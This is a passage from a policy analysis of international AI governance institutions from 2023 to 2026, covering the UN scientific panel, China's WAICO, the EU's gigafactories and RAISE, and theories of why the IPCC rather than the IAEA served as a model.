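The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. The report's subjects include the economy, the environment, democracy, culture and child safety, according to UN News (2026). The panel warned that current safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

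The United Nations (2026) called this the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The International AI Safety Report had already appeared in two full editions, so the description is fair only because the UN panel covers more subjects and answers to a body that includes nearly every country. The safety report had reached a similar conclusion about safeguards, but Bengio led both projects, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

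The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the attendance as more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives it as more than 4,200 participants from over 170 countries. By either count, the meeting included many of the countries that earlier initiatives had left out.

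The Global Dialogue's results were modest. The resolution asked only for a summary by the co-chairs, which identified some "emerging areas of convergence". Recurring themes included closing the gap in access to AI, building capacity and infrastructure, and protecting human rights and children. South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called for financing and measurable progress to back up governments' existing commitments. Developing countries had gained a place in the discussion but were still asking for the money that negotiators had removed from the Compact.

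The co-chairs of the next Dialogue, in New York in 2027, must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will inform a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue. The panel may have published only one comprehensive report by then, although its members' terms run until February 2029.

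### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On 26 July 2025, a month before the Assembly created the panel, Premier Li Qiang announced China's plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai (Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025)). China also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the event, according to Fudan University.

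On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva Dialogue opened, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish WAICO. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia among the signatories, and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. WAICO will be based in Shanghai. Its members were still settling its leadership and governance when SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* appeared.

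China has justified WAICO mainly by referring to the UN and to developing countries, rather than to an older technical agency such as the IAEA. The Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) emphasises that the organisation will follow the purposes of the UN Charter. CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle of Friends"?* (2026) presents WAICO as a response to calls from the Global South. The reference to the Charter shows whom WAICO wants to reassure, but the Charter offers very little as a model for how an AI organisation should work.

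Guterres attended the signing, which supports China's claim that WAICO will complement the UN. The two could still compete for the attention of developing countries, especially if China pays for training and computing that the UN cannot afford. WAICO also has a firmer legal basis than the UN panel, because its members signed a treaty, whereas the Assembly can end the panel by resolution. In 2024 the advisory body had found little support for a new organisation with powers of enforcement. WAICO's 29 founders were willing to create a new organisation, but China describes its purpose as cooperation and has not proposed that it inspect anyone's AI systems.

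## 2024 to 2025: what was built in the name of a "CERN for AI"

The UN's advisory body thought AI needed a more distributed arrangement than CERN's, and Europe is now building one. The European Commission has used the phrase "CERN for AI" for two programmes, the gigafactories (very large computing centres) and RAISE (a research network). In early December 2026, the EU had not yet chosen anyone to build the gigafactories, and RAISE was a pilot with no laboratory of its own.

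### How CERN works

By the late 1940s, particle physics needed machines that most European countries could not afford alone. The French physicist Louis de Broglie formally proposed a shared laboratory in December 1949, according to CERN's *Origins*. Governments were then trying several ways to bring western Europe together, including a common authority for coal and steel, as Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025) describes.

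CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, normally sets each member's contribution in proportion to its national income, but gives every member one vote in the governing council. A state that joins late must also pay towards equipment the others have already bought, and one that falls about two years behind with its payments can lose its vote. The staff may not take instructions from any government. CERN must have "no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or make them generally available.

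Building an accelerator encouraged cooperation because the machine works only as a whole, so the members had to agree on where to put it. They chose Geneva, where CERN's Proton Synchrotron started up in 1959 and was briefly the most powerful accelerator in the world.

### One name for several proposals

In 2017, Marcus proposed an international research project to teach machines to read and make the results a public good. He thought university laboratories were too small for the hardest problems in AI and that companies had little reason to work on them. The CLAIRE network's 2018 proposal would have linked Europe's AI laboratories to a central hub with its own large computing facility.

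In March 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes data for training AI, started a petition for an international, publicly funded computing centre with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Researchers would use it to train models that anyone could download and study.

A month later Ian Hogarth, who would soon lead the British AI taskforce, imagined nearly the reverse in a Financial Times essay. Researchers would try to build "God-like" AI only at a highly secure, isolated site he called the Island, and governments would ban such work everywhere else. That October, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a similar arrangement in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, with a consortium of states as the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

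LAION's plan and MAGIC each resembled CERN in part. LAION's plan kept CERN's openness and would give everyone powerful models. MAGIC kept CERN's joint control by governments but would stop everyone else from building such models. Supporters of one had good reason to oppose the other, so the popularity of the phrase "CERN for AI" in 2023 is weak evidence of support for any particular laboratory.

The most detailed plan came from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank concerned with both safety and Europe's competitiveness. In a 2024 report, it proposed a laboratory whose core mission would be the science of trustworthy AI, with several research teams trying different approaches. It estimated that the laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years, mainly because of the computing required.

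*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) bases the laboratory's management on ARPA, the American defence research agency. ARPA gives individual programme managers wide freedom to choose projects and stop failing ones, whereas at CERN delegates from the member governments approve the programmes. An ARPA-style laboratory could change direction faster, which matters in AI, but the governments paying for it would have less say over the research.

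### From one laboratory to seven gigafactories

At the Paris summit in February 2025, von der Leyen moved the CERN comparison from the research council she had promised in 2024 to the gigafactories. The gigafactories would serve all scientists and companies, "not just the biggest", according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the plan then was to spend €20 billion on four of them.

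Europe already had a smaller programme. EuroHPC, a joint supercomputing body of the EU and participating countries, is setting up 19 "AI factories" around public supercomputers. The most advanced will have up to 25,000 advanced AI chips, enough for medium-sized models but not the largest ones.

The call for gigafactories opened on 30 July 2026 and allows up to seven. Four would have at least 75,000 chips each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Each of the three larger sites would have at least as many chips as the centre LAION wanted, and the chips would be much newer.

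The headline figure of €30 billion is also close to what the Centre for Future Generations asked for, but about €20 billion of it would come from private investors. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) gives the EU's share as up to €500 million for each smaller site and €1 billion for each larger one, or €5 billion in all, which national governments would match. Only the first €1 billion of the EU's money is firm, because the other €4 billion depends on a post-2027 EU budget that governments have yet to agree on.

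Companies will lead the consortia that build and run the gigafactories. The EU and national governments will promise to buy computing time once a site is working, rather than pay for construction directly. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU can spend up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment on these purchases, and national governments must spend at least as much as the EU does. Public bodies get a guaranteed share of the time in return, and the owners sell the rest.

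The owners may sell it to customers anywhere in the world, including the large American cloud companies, which can run their share of a site independently. Open Future sees a contradiction, because the EU wants the gigafactories to reduce its dependence on those same companies. The risk is real, but the tender requires a site that starts with a few dominant customers to have a plan, with deadlines, for finding others. Dependence on American hardware will be harder to avoid. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the chips.

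Some gigafactories may span several sites. In November 2026, Nokia, Telia and three other firms formed a consortium to bid for one that would have computers in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026).

Bids for the three larger gigafactories were due on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for the other four to 4 February 2027 because some governments needed more time to approve their contributions. CERN's members, by contrast, agreed how to divide the costs before building anything.

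### RAISE, the other "CERN for AI"

The Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025. *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (Science|Business, 2025) describes it as how the Commission intends to keep von der Leyen's 2024 promise. RAISE is a "virtual institute" that links existing researchers and facilities through grants. Its pilot has €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The Centre for Future Generations had asked for roughly 300 times the pilot's budget. Horizon Europe is also giving €600 million to the gigafactories.

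The planned grants include funding for AI models for materials science and climate research, a doctoral network and laboratory automation. University groups mostly welcomed them but wanted much more money. Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called RAISE "a process rather than a structure". Several people at the launch also worried that some projects might not start until 2028 or 2029.

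In June 2026 two Commission departments were running RAISE, one responsible for AI in science and the other for research on AI itself, according to DZS (2026), the Czech agency for international education. The Commission was still looking for scientists for an advisory board that would help set the research agenda. In October, companies and foundations including Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the Novo Nordisk Foundation made the first pledges of support, which can be computing, software or training. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) also reported that CERN, whose name the programme had borrowed, would take part by building a large AI model for physics with the French developer Mistral.

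| | CERN | AI factories | Gigafactories | RAISE pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Members pay according to national income | EU and participating countries share the cost | About €10 billion public and €20 billion private, mostly not yet committed | €107 million in EU grants |
| Equipment | Accelerators shared by all members | 19 centres | Up to seven, some possibly split between countries | None of its own |
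| Owner | CERN | Mostly public bodies | Consortia led by industry | No facility to own |
| Access | Scientists from around the world | Researchers, public bodies and companies, with free support for small firms | Customers worldwide, with a guaranteed share for public bodies | Grant winners and users of its online platforms |
| Status in December 2026 | In operation | Being set up | Bidding | Pilot |

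RAISE is closer to CERN in its rules than in its size. Horizon Europe, which funds RAISE, requires open access to the scientific articles it pays for and has concentrated on civilian research. The gigafactories will have the expensive machines, but a company that trains a commercial model there will expect to keep it secret. Neither programme gives each country an equal vote over a common laboratory. The AI factories come nearest to CERN's public ownership and shared costs, although the Commission has used CERN's name to promote RAISE and the gigafactories.

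### The Manhattan Project as a rival precedent

In the United States the favourite comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The US Army ran it from 1942 and spent about $2 billion. It had the concentrated money and talent that people admire in CERN, but it worked for one country's military and published almost nothing until the war ended.

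In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as people at most kinds of mental work. It wanted Congress to offer long-term contracts and funding to leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The original Manhattan Project also relied on companies. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, but it had no bomb business of its own to protect, whereas the AI companies were already competing to build AGI with private money.

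*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) raises a different objection, that China would respond to such a project and might sabotage it. Secrecy would offer little protection because data centres on that scale are easy to find.

A year after the commission's report, on 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The order called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directed the Department of Energy to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories, train AI models on the data, and use the models to speed up research in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. The order's stated aims did not include building AGI.

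Some of the laboratories in the Genesis Mission, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, began as part of the Manhattan Project. But that is weak evidence that the Genesis Mission was modelled on the Manhattan Project. The order used the precedent mainly as a justification, and the work it describes is more like that of RAISE, which also applies AI to science through existing institutions. The department owns the laboratories and can direct them, an advantage the Commission lacks. Nvidia and Google, which are helping RAISE, are also partners in the Genesis Mission.

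### Why nobody built a shared international laboratory

When CERN was founded, no company was making money from high-energy physics, so the laboratory did not have to outbid industry for staff. By 2023, a few companies had the best AI models, many of the best researchers and far more computing power than any university, so a public laboratory would have started well behind them.

Supporters see that lead as the reason to build a CERN for AI. The Centre for Future Generations argues that Europe lacks trustworthy AI of its own, and that helping scientists adopt AI tools, as RAISE does, leaves this deeper problem unsolved. Two of its researchers add that catching up will only become more expensive (Pataki and Reddel, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*). CERN's history is encouraging, because it began behind the American laboratories and overtook them for a time within six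 years of its convention. But those laboratories were publicly funded. If the cost of catching up with private companies keeps rising, €30–35 billion may not be enough either, and governments would have to keep paying after the first three years.

The commercial and military value of AI is a greater obstacle to a worldwide laboratory. CERN's members can publish their results because a new particle measurement gives nobody a weapon or a product. A laboratory that published a leading AI model would make it available to every competitor and army. If it kept the model secret, its members would have to agree on who could use it and trust one another not to steal it.

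Hogarth, Hausenloy and their co-authors would reply that such a dangerous technology belongs in one well-guarded place. That may be a good argument for safety, but the United States and China would have to give up their separate programmes, much as countries would have had to give up their own nuclear work under the Baruch Plan. In 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposed a joint research project on AI safety, which would require less of the two countries, though its researchers would still need access to the companies' models.

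Hardware also ages much faster in AI than in particle physics. The Proton Synchrotron is still part of CERN's accelerator chain after 67 years, while AI chips can fall behind within two or three. Von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025, but the first may not open until the second half of 2028, since the winners will have up to 18 months to start operating. A public laboratory could buy its chips in stages, as the gigafactories will, or rent computing time. Companies also have to replace their chips, so the problem is mostly one of money and speed. Still, it helps explain why European governments preferred to be customers, since the private owners will carry more of the risk that a site becomes outdated.

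AI computing is also much easier to divide among countries than CERN's accelerator, which could not be split between sites. Very large training runs work best with the chips close together, but most other work can go to whichever centre has room. When the Commission announced its plan in 2025, Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre, advised it to build on EuroHPC's existing facilities instead of "reinventing the wheel" (Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025)). The EU now expects to have gigafactories in at least seven countries.

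## Why some precedents were followed and others were not

The designers of the new AI institutions mostly copied what was readily available, such as a document their own officials had just written or an older treaty from the same organisation. The table gives the strongest evidence for classing each precedent as a model, a justification or a label.

| Precedent | New institution | Class | Strongest evidence |
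|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments of July 2023 | G7 code of conduct | Model | Several phrases are almost identical |
| Earlier Council of Europe treaties | AI convention | Model | The drafters named their sources for individual clauses |
| UN advisory body of 2023 | UN scientific panel | Model | Its members proposed choosing the panel much as the UN had chosen them |
| COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce | British AI safety institute | Model for working methods | Ministers named the features they were copying during the design |
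| NIST's earlier testing work | American AI safety institute | Model | Same agency, same type of contract, similar tests |
| IPCC | International AI Safety Report | Model for principles more than procedures | The founding documents cite the IPCC and reuse its wording |
| IPCC | UN scientific panel | Model for some features | The advisory body named it in advance |
| G7 and G20 summits | AI summits | Probably a model | An official who prepared Bletchley had prepared G7 and G20 meetings |
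| IPCC | Panel proposed in 2018 | Justification | Macron cited it without singling out any procedure |
| IAEA | None | Justification | Guterres praised it without asking for inspectors |
| Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission | Justification | The order borrows its urgency but describes different work |
| CERN | Gigafactories and RAISE | Label | Neither has a laboratory that member states own together |
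| Cold War hotline | United States–China incident channel | Label so far | The governments have published no procedures |
| UN climate conferences | AI summits | Label | The summits have no treaty or secretariat |

OpenAI's founders proposed an agency modeled on the IAEA's inspections, but nobody built it. The new institutions usually copied from organizations with which they shared staff or a host. The IPCC is the main exception. The British drafters could borrow from its procedures without such ties because the procedures are public and detailed.

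The early choices probably involved little careful comparison. In March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment observed that people proposing AI institutions had listed many analogies from other fields but seldom examined their relevance in detail.

### Five explanations

Five factors might explain which precedents were followed, though none fits every case: technical similarity to AI, cost and speed, the interests of leading states and companies, an existing organisation ready to host, and a shock that makes states accept constraints.

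Technical similarity to AI can explain only some of the choices of precedent. It fits the cases of the IAEA and CERN, which were not followed, since software is harder to track than uranium and computing is easier to divide between countries than an accelerator. But the British closely followed the Vaccine Taskforce, even though buying vaccines has very little in common with testing AI models. Similarity of task explains that choice better, because both the taskforce and the British AI unit had to recruit specialists quickly and work with companies that knew more than the government did. However, almost any institution shares some task with an AI body, so this explanation rules out very few precedents.

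Most governments chose arrangements they could set up quickly with few staff and no treaty, as an explanation based on cost and speed would predict. The G7 wrote its code in five months, and Britain organised the Bletchley summit in less. But the Council of Europe spent more than four years on a binding treaty, and European governments plan to put about €10 billion of public money into gigafactories. Cost also doesn't explain why the G7 left out outside examiners like FATF's, who would have been cheap compared with a laboratory or an inspectorate.

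The interests of leading states and companies better predict what governments leave out. Governments usually dropped the features of a precedent that would have constrained the countries and companies at the front of the field. For example, the G7 code has no graders and the AI convention has no court. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) describes two cases of American influence. A government representative at the OECD told him that the chairman of the 2019 AI Principles talks steered them towards a text the United States could accept. At the Council of Europe, governments excluded observers from the most sensitive negotiations because the United States did not want its position made public.

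Interests are much less useful for explaining which precedent governments picked. American interests cannot explain why Britain borrowed from a vaccine unit, and the UN panel exists even though the United States voted against appointing its members. *Theorizing global AI governance* (Tallberg 2026) recommends studying domestic politics as well as power, interests and norms. The American record supports this recommendation, because the United States had the leading AI companies under both Biden and Trump but supported the International AI Safety Report under Biden and declined to under Trump.

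When an existing organization is ready to host a new institution, governments should tend to follow precedents that the organization already knows. NIST, the OECD and the Council of Europe all fit this pattern. Hosts also seem to supply much of what a new body needs at the start. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) rated fifteen AI institutions and instruments from 0 to 5, with a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. GPAI, the OECD Principles and the Council of Europe convention scored 4, while the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which had no permanent host, scored 2. However, some institutions were never built even though hosts were available. The IAEA could have opened an AI department, and CERN could have run a joint AI laboratory.

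The last explanation predicts strict institutions after a disaster and weak ones otherwise. ChatGPT surprised governments but was not a disaster. AI came up in about 39 speeches at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in 2023, compared with two mentions in 2017, according to figures that Natorski cites. Many new institutions soon followed, most of them without powers. Hatz found that scholars often contrast today's disagreement about AI's risks with the shared alarm after Hiroshima.

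But a shock is not enough, since the Baruch Plan failed only sixteen months after Hiroshima. It isn't always necessary either, as the EU and the Council of Europe were working on binding rules before ChatGPT appeared, without an AI disaster to prompt them.

### Is creation a last resort?

A theory from the study of trade institutions combines several of these explanations. Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), argue that governments facing a new problem consider four options in order. They first use the institution that already deals with such problems, as they would refer a new virus to the World Health Organization. If that institution is unsuitable, they select another existing one, then try changing the rules of an existing one, and create a new institution only if the other options fail.

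The order follows from how Jupille and colleagues assume governments decide, which is by stopping at the first option that is good enough. Much of the older theory treated governments as if they could foresee the results of every possible design and choose the best, but Jupille and colleagues assume they know much less. Starting from what exists also limits the risk. They therefore expect governments to create new institutions rarely and slowly, and most likely after a breakdown or a major crisis.

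The opening example is the Mixed Courts of Egypt, an international tribunal for commercial disputes. Merchants were calling for such a tribunal by the mid-nineteenth century, but the courts opened only in 1876, after long negotiations. By their fiftieth anniversary they had seventy judges and about 14,000 support staff.

The record of AI governance supports the theory on how often governments create new institutions. Of the 17 AI frameworks Natorski sorts by origin, 11 belong to an organisation or forum that already existed. One of the six new ones, GPAI, later moved closer to its old host. Natorski attributes GPAI's difficulties to French and Canadian dominance, an uncertain budget and an unclear mandate.

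Governments did not always consider adapting existing institutions before creating new ones. The Council of Europe roughly followed that order, since its planners considered amending older treaties before governments chose to write a new one. Canada and France did the reverse, proposing a new panel in 2018 and turning to the OECD after the United States objected. Britain created a summit series in 2023 although the G7, the OECD and GPAI were already working on AI. None of those three included China, so they may not have suited Sunak's purpose, but there is little sign that he tried to adapt them first.

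Governments may have created AI governance institutions early because these committed them to very little. A court with thousands of staff is a commitment that is hard to reverse, so governments have reason to exhaust the alternatives first. They have less reason to do so before setting up a summit with no secretariat or a panel of 40 experts with no new money.

The theory also helps explain the UN panel's history. In the book's *Conclusion* (2013), Jupille and colleagues report that governments agree quickly when they cannot foresee who will gain or lose from an institution, and then fight over changing it. The General Assembly created the panel without a vote, and six months later the United States forced a vote on its members. The theory fits this case only loosely, because the dispute was about whether the UN should do this work at all.

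China's decision to create WAICO fits the order better than Bletchley does. Guey and colleagues found that the Western-led bodies mostly limited membership by shared values, region or capability, while the UN bodies were open to everyone but based their work on human rights. No operating multilateral body in their sample focused on development and had open membership without a test of values. They describe WAICO as "competitive regime creation", in which a dissatisfied state builds a rival institution. The comparison may be too favourable to WAICO, because they coded it from China's stated plans and several of the others from negotiated texts. Their score of 1 out of 5 for WAICO's organisation is also out of date, because they were writing in June 2026, a month before the founding agreement.

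### Imitation as a rival account

*The iron cage revisited*, a 1983 paper by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell that was reprinted in 2000, describes three processes that make organisations in the same field alike. Coercive pressure comes from regulators and others with power over an organisation, and normative pressure comes from professions that spread the same standards from one employer to the next. The third is imitation, which is strongest when nobody can tell what works. Managers then copy an organisation that looks successful or respectable.

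In this account, a government that imitates others can copy an institution that has no results yet. In the theory of Jupille and colleagues, by contrast, a government searches for an option that is good enough, so it needs at least a rough idea of how well the available options perform before it acts.

National AI safety institutes seem to have spread by imitation. Araujo and colleagues concluded that the British preparations for Bletchley had heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes, and they counted seven jurisdictions with similar bodies by October 2024. Japan founded its institute in February 2024, the same month the British institute reported that it had begun testing models with the companies' cooperation. Nobody could have known yet whether such testing made AI safer. Singapore fits both theories, because it copied the British idea but gave the new role to a research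 centre it had funded since 2022.

These later governments were copying Britain's AI institute, so they had no need to study the Vaccine Taskforce. Other new institutions may likewise replace the older ones that inspired them as the model to copy. In a lecture also called *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) suggested adding convening and proselytising to the original three processes. Britain did both at Bletchley, and Araujo and colleagues note that governments used the first two summits to make announcements about their institutes.

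Imitation also explains why AI projects borrow the names of older institutions, which the search for a good enough institution does not. Calling a computing programme a "CERN for AI" gives it some of CERN's prestige without requiring it to adopt CERN's rules. Imitation may also explain why so many AI institutions do similar work. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith 2026) describes rapid growth in partly overlapping arrangements. An earlier study by Geith and others, summarised by Guey and colleagues, coded more than a hundred institutions and found only weak differences in function. If governments created new bodies only where existing ones fell short, there should be less overlap.

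The theory has limits here. According to Powell, it applies to well-structured fields, and AI governance in 2023 was hardly one. He also said that a reviewer today would ask how organisations abandon a practice, and whether similar processes can make organisations differ. Both questions apply to the AI institutes, since Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025 and the EU gave its AI Office powers that the others lack. Prestige did not lead to imitation either, since the IAEA was the most famous organisation in the debate and no one copied it.

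### Why the IPCC had successors and the IAEA had none

The IPCC comparison led to the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, while the IAEA comparison led to no new institution. Both comparisons had prominent supporters in 2023, including the heads of leading AI companies, so publicity and corporate endorsement cannot explain the difference.

Technical similarity partly explains which precedents were followed, because methods for reviewing research transfer to a new subject more easily than methods for tracking nuclear material. But inspectors could at least count AI chips. If technical differences had been the main obstacle, governments would probably have started with the part that transfers, such as an international register of large data centres. The IAEA's own safeguards started similarly small. No group of leading AI powers has set up even a limited register with inspections.

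The important difference between WAICO and the IAEA is that WAICO does not carry out inspections. Both have a founding treaty and a headquarters, but WAICO's members signed its treaty within a year of China's announcement, so governments could evidently create an AI organisation by treaty when they wanted one. The time needed to negotiate a treaty therefore does not seem to explain why they did not copy the IAEA, even though Bengio's team finished an interim report in a fraction of the time that governments needed to negotiate the IAEA's Statute.

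The remaining explanation is state interests, particularly whose consent each kind of body needs. A scientific report needs willing authors and a government or organisation to host them. The 2026 safety report came out even though the United States refused to support it. An inspectorate cannot work around a refusal by the United States or China. If either country kept inspectors out, the agency would miss much of what it was created to watch, and the other country would have little reason to let inspectors in.

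American officials also objected to scientific panels, but their opposition prevented only the bodies that needed American cooperation. State interests are therefore the best of the three explanations for why the IPCC had successors and the IAEA did not.

Interests explain the form of those successors less well. Neither AI body has the IPCC's line-by-line approval, which governments would have copied if they had cared only about control. The need for speed is a more likely reason for its absence.

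### Were the comparisons just decoration?

A sceptic might say that politics decided everything and that officials added the precedents afterwards to make their choices look respectable. This fairly describes the labels and several of the justifications. Natorski's findings give the sceptic some support: states remained decisive in setting agendas, negotiating texts and carrying them out, even when many companies and civil society groups took part.

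But it is a poor description of the models. Without the White House commitments, Japan would still have wanted a G7 code and the G7 would probably have written one, but with different wording. Without the Vaccine Taskforce, Sunak might still have set up an AI unit, but perhaps with a career official in charge and an ordinary place in a department. A political decision to act on AI leaves such details open, and officials with only a few months will take many of them from examples they know.

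A comparison can also be useful when nobody copies the older institution. Hatz's review found that researchers took concepts such as deterrence from nuclear history, learned from failures, and used old proposals to make radical ideas respectable enough to discuss. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the papers reviewed, adapts Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" by combining regulation at home with shared benefits and limits on selling chips to countries that stay out. The UN advisory body's outline of a possible future agency includes verification and the promotion of peaceful uses, both functions of the IAEA. The IAEA has therefore influenced the options open to governments, even if they never create the new agency.

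### Is it too early to judge?

The IAEA's powers came late, so a few years may seem too short to judge that its example failed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes a version of this argument. It lists three common criticisms of the comparison: disagreement about AI's risks, the intangible nature of software, and the IAEA's own record. It predicts that the AI summits and Bengio's reports will help with the disagreement. The reports may have helped, but the summits have since moved away from AI's risks.

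The objection is right about the future. A serious accident, or a period in which the United States and China both felt vulnerable, could change what the two countries are willing to accept. One of the studies Hatz reviewed argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments may also turn to precedents that had little influence before 2026. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* points to the World Health Organization's binding rules on reporting epidemics. Those rules might be a better model for handling an AI agent that spreads between countries than a hotline designed for missiles.

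None of this changes which precedents the designers used between 2023 and 2025, because the evidence is in documents they have already written. Institutions can also weaken over time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the British institute's mandate shifted twice in its first 15 months. It also calls the international network of institutes' coordinating role increasingly nominal, because the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments.

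The IAEA's inspectors also had a right of access on paper from the beginning, which later governments could extend. Among the AI institutions founded between 2023 and 2025, only the EU's AI Office started with a comparable power over developers. The others would need a new law or treaty to grow in the same way.
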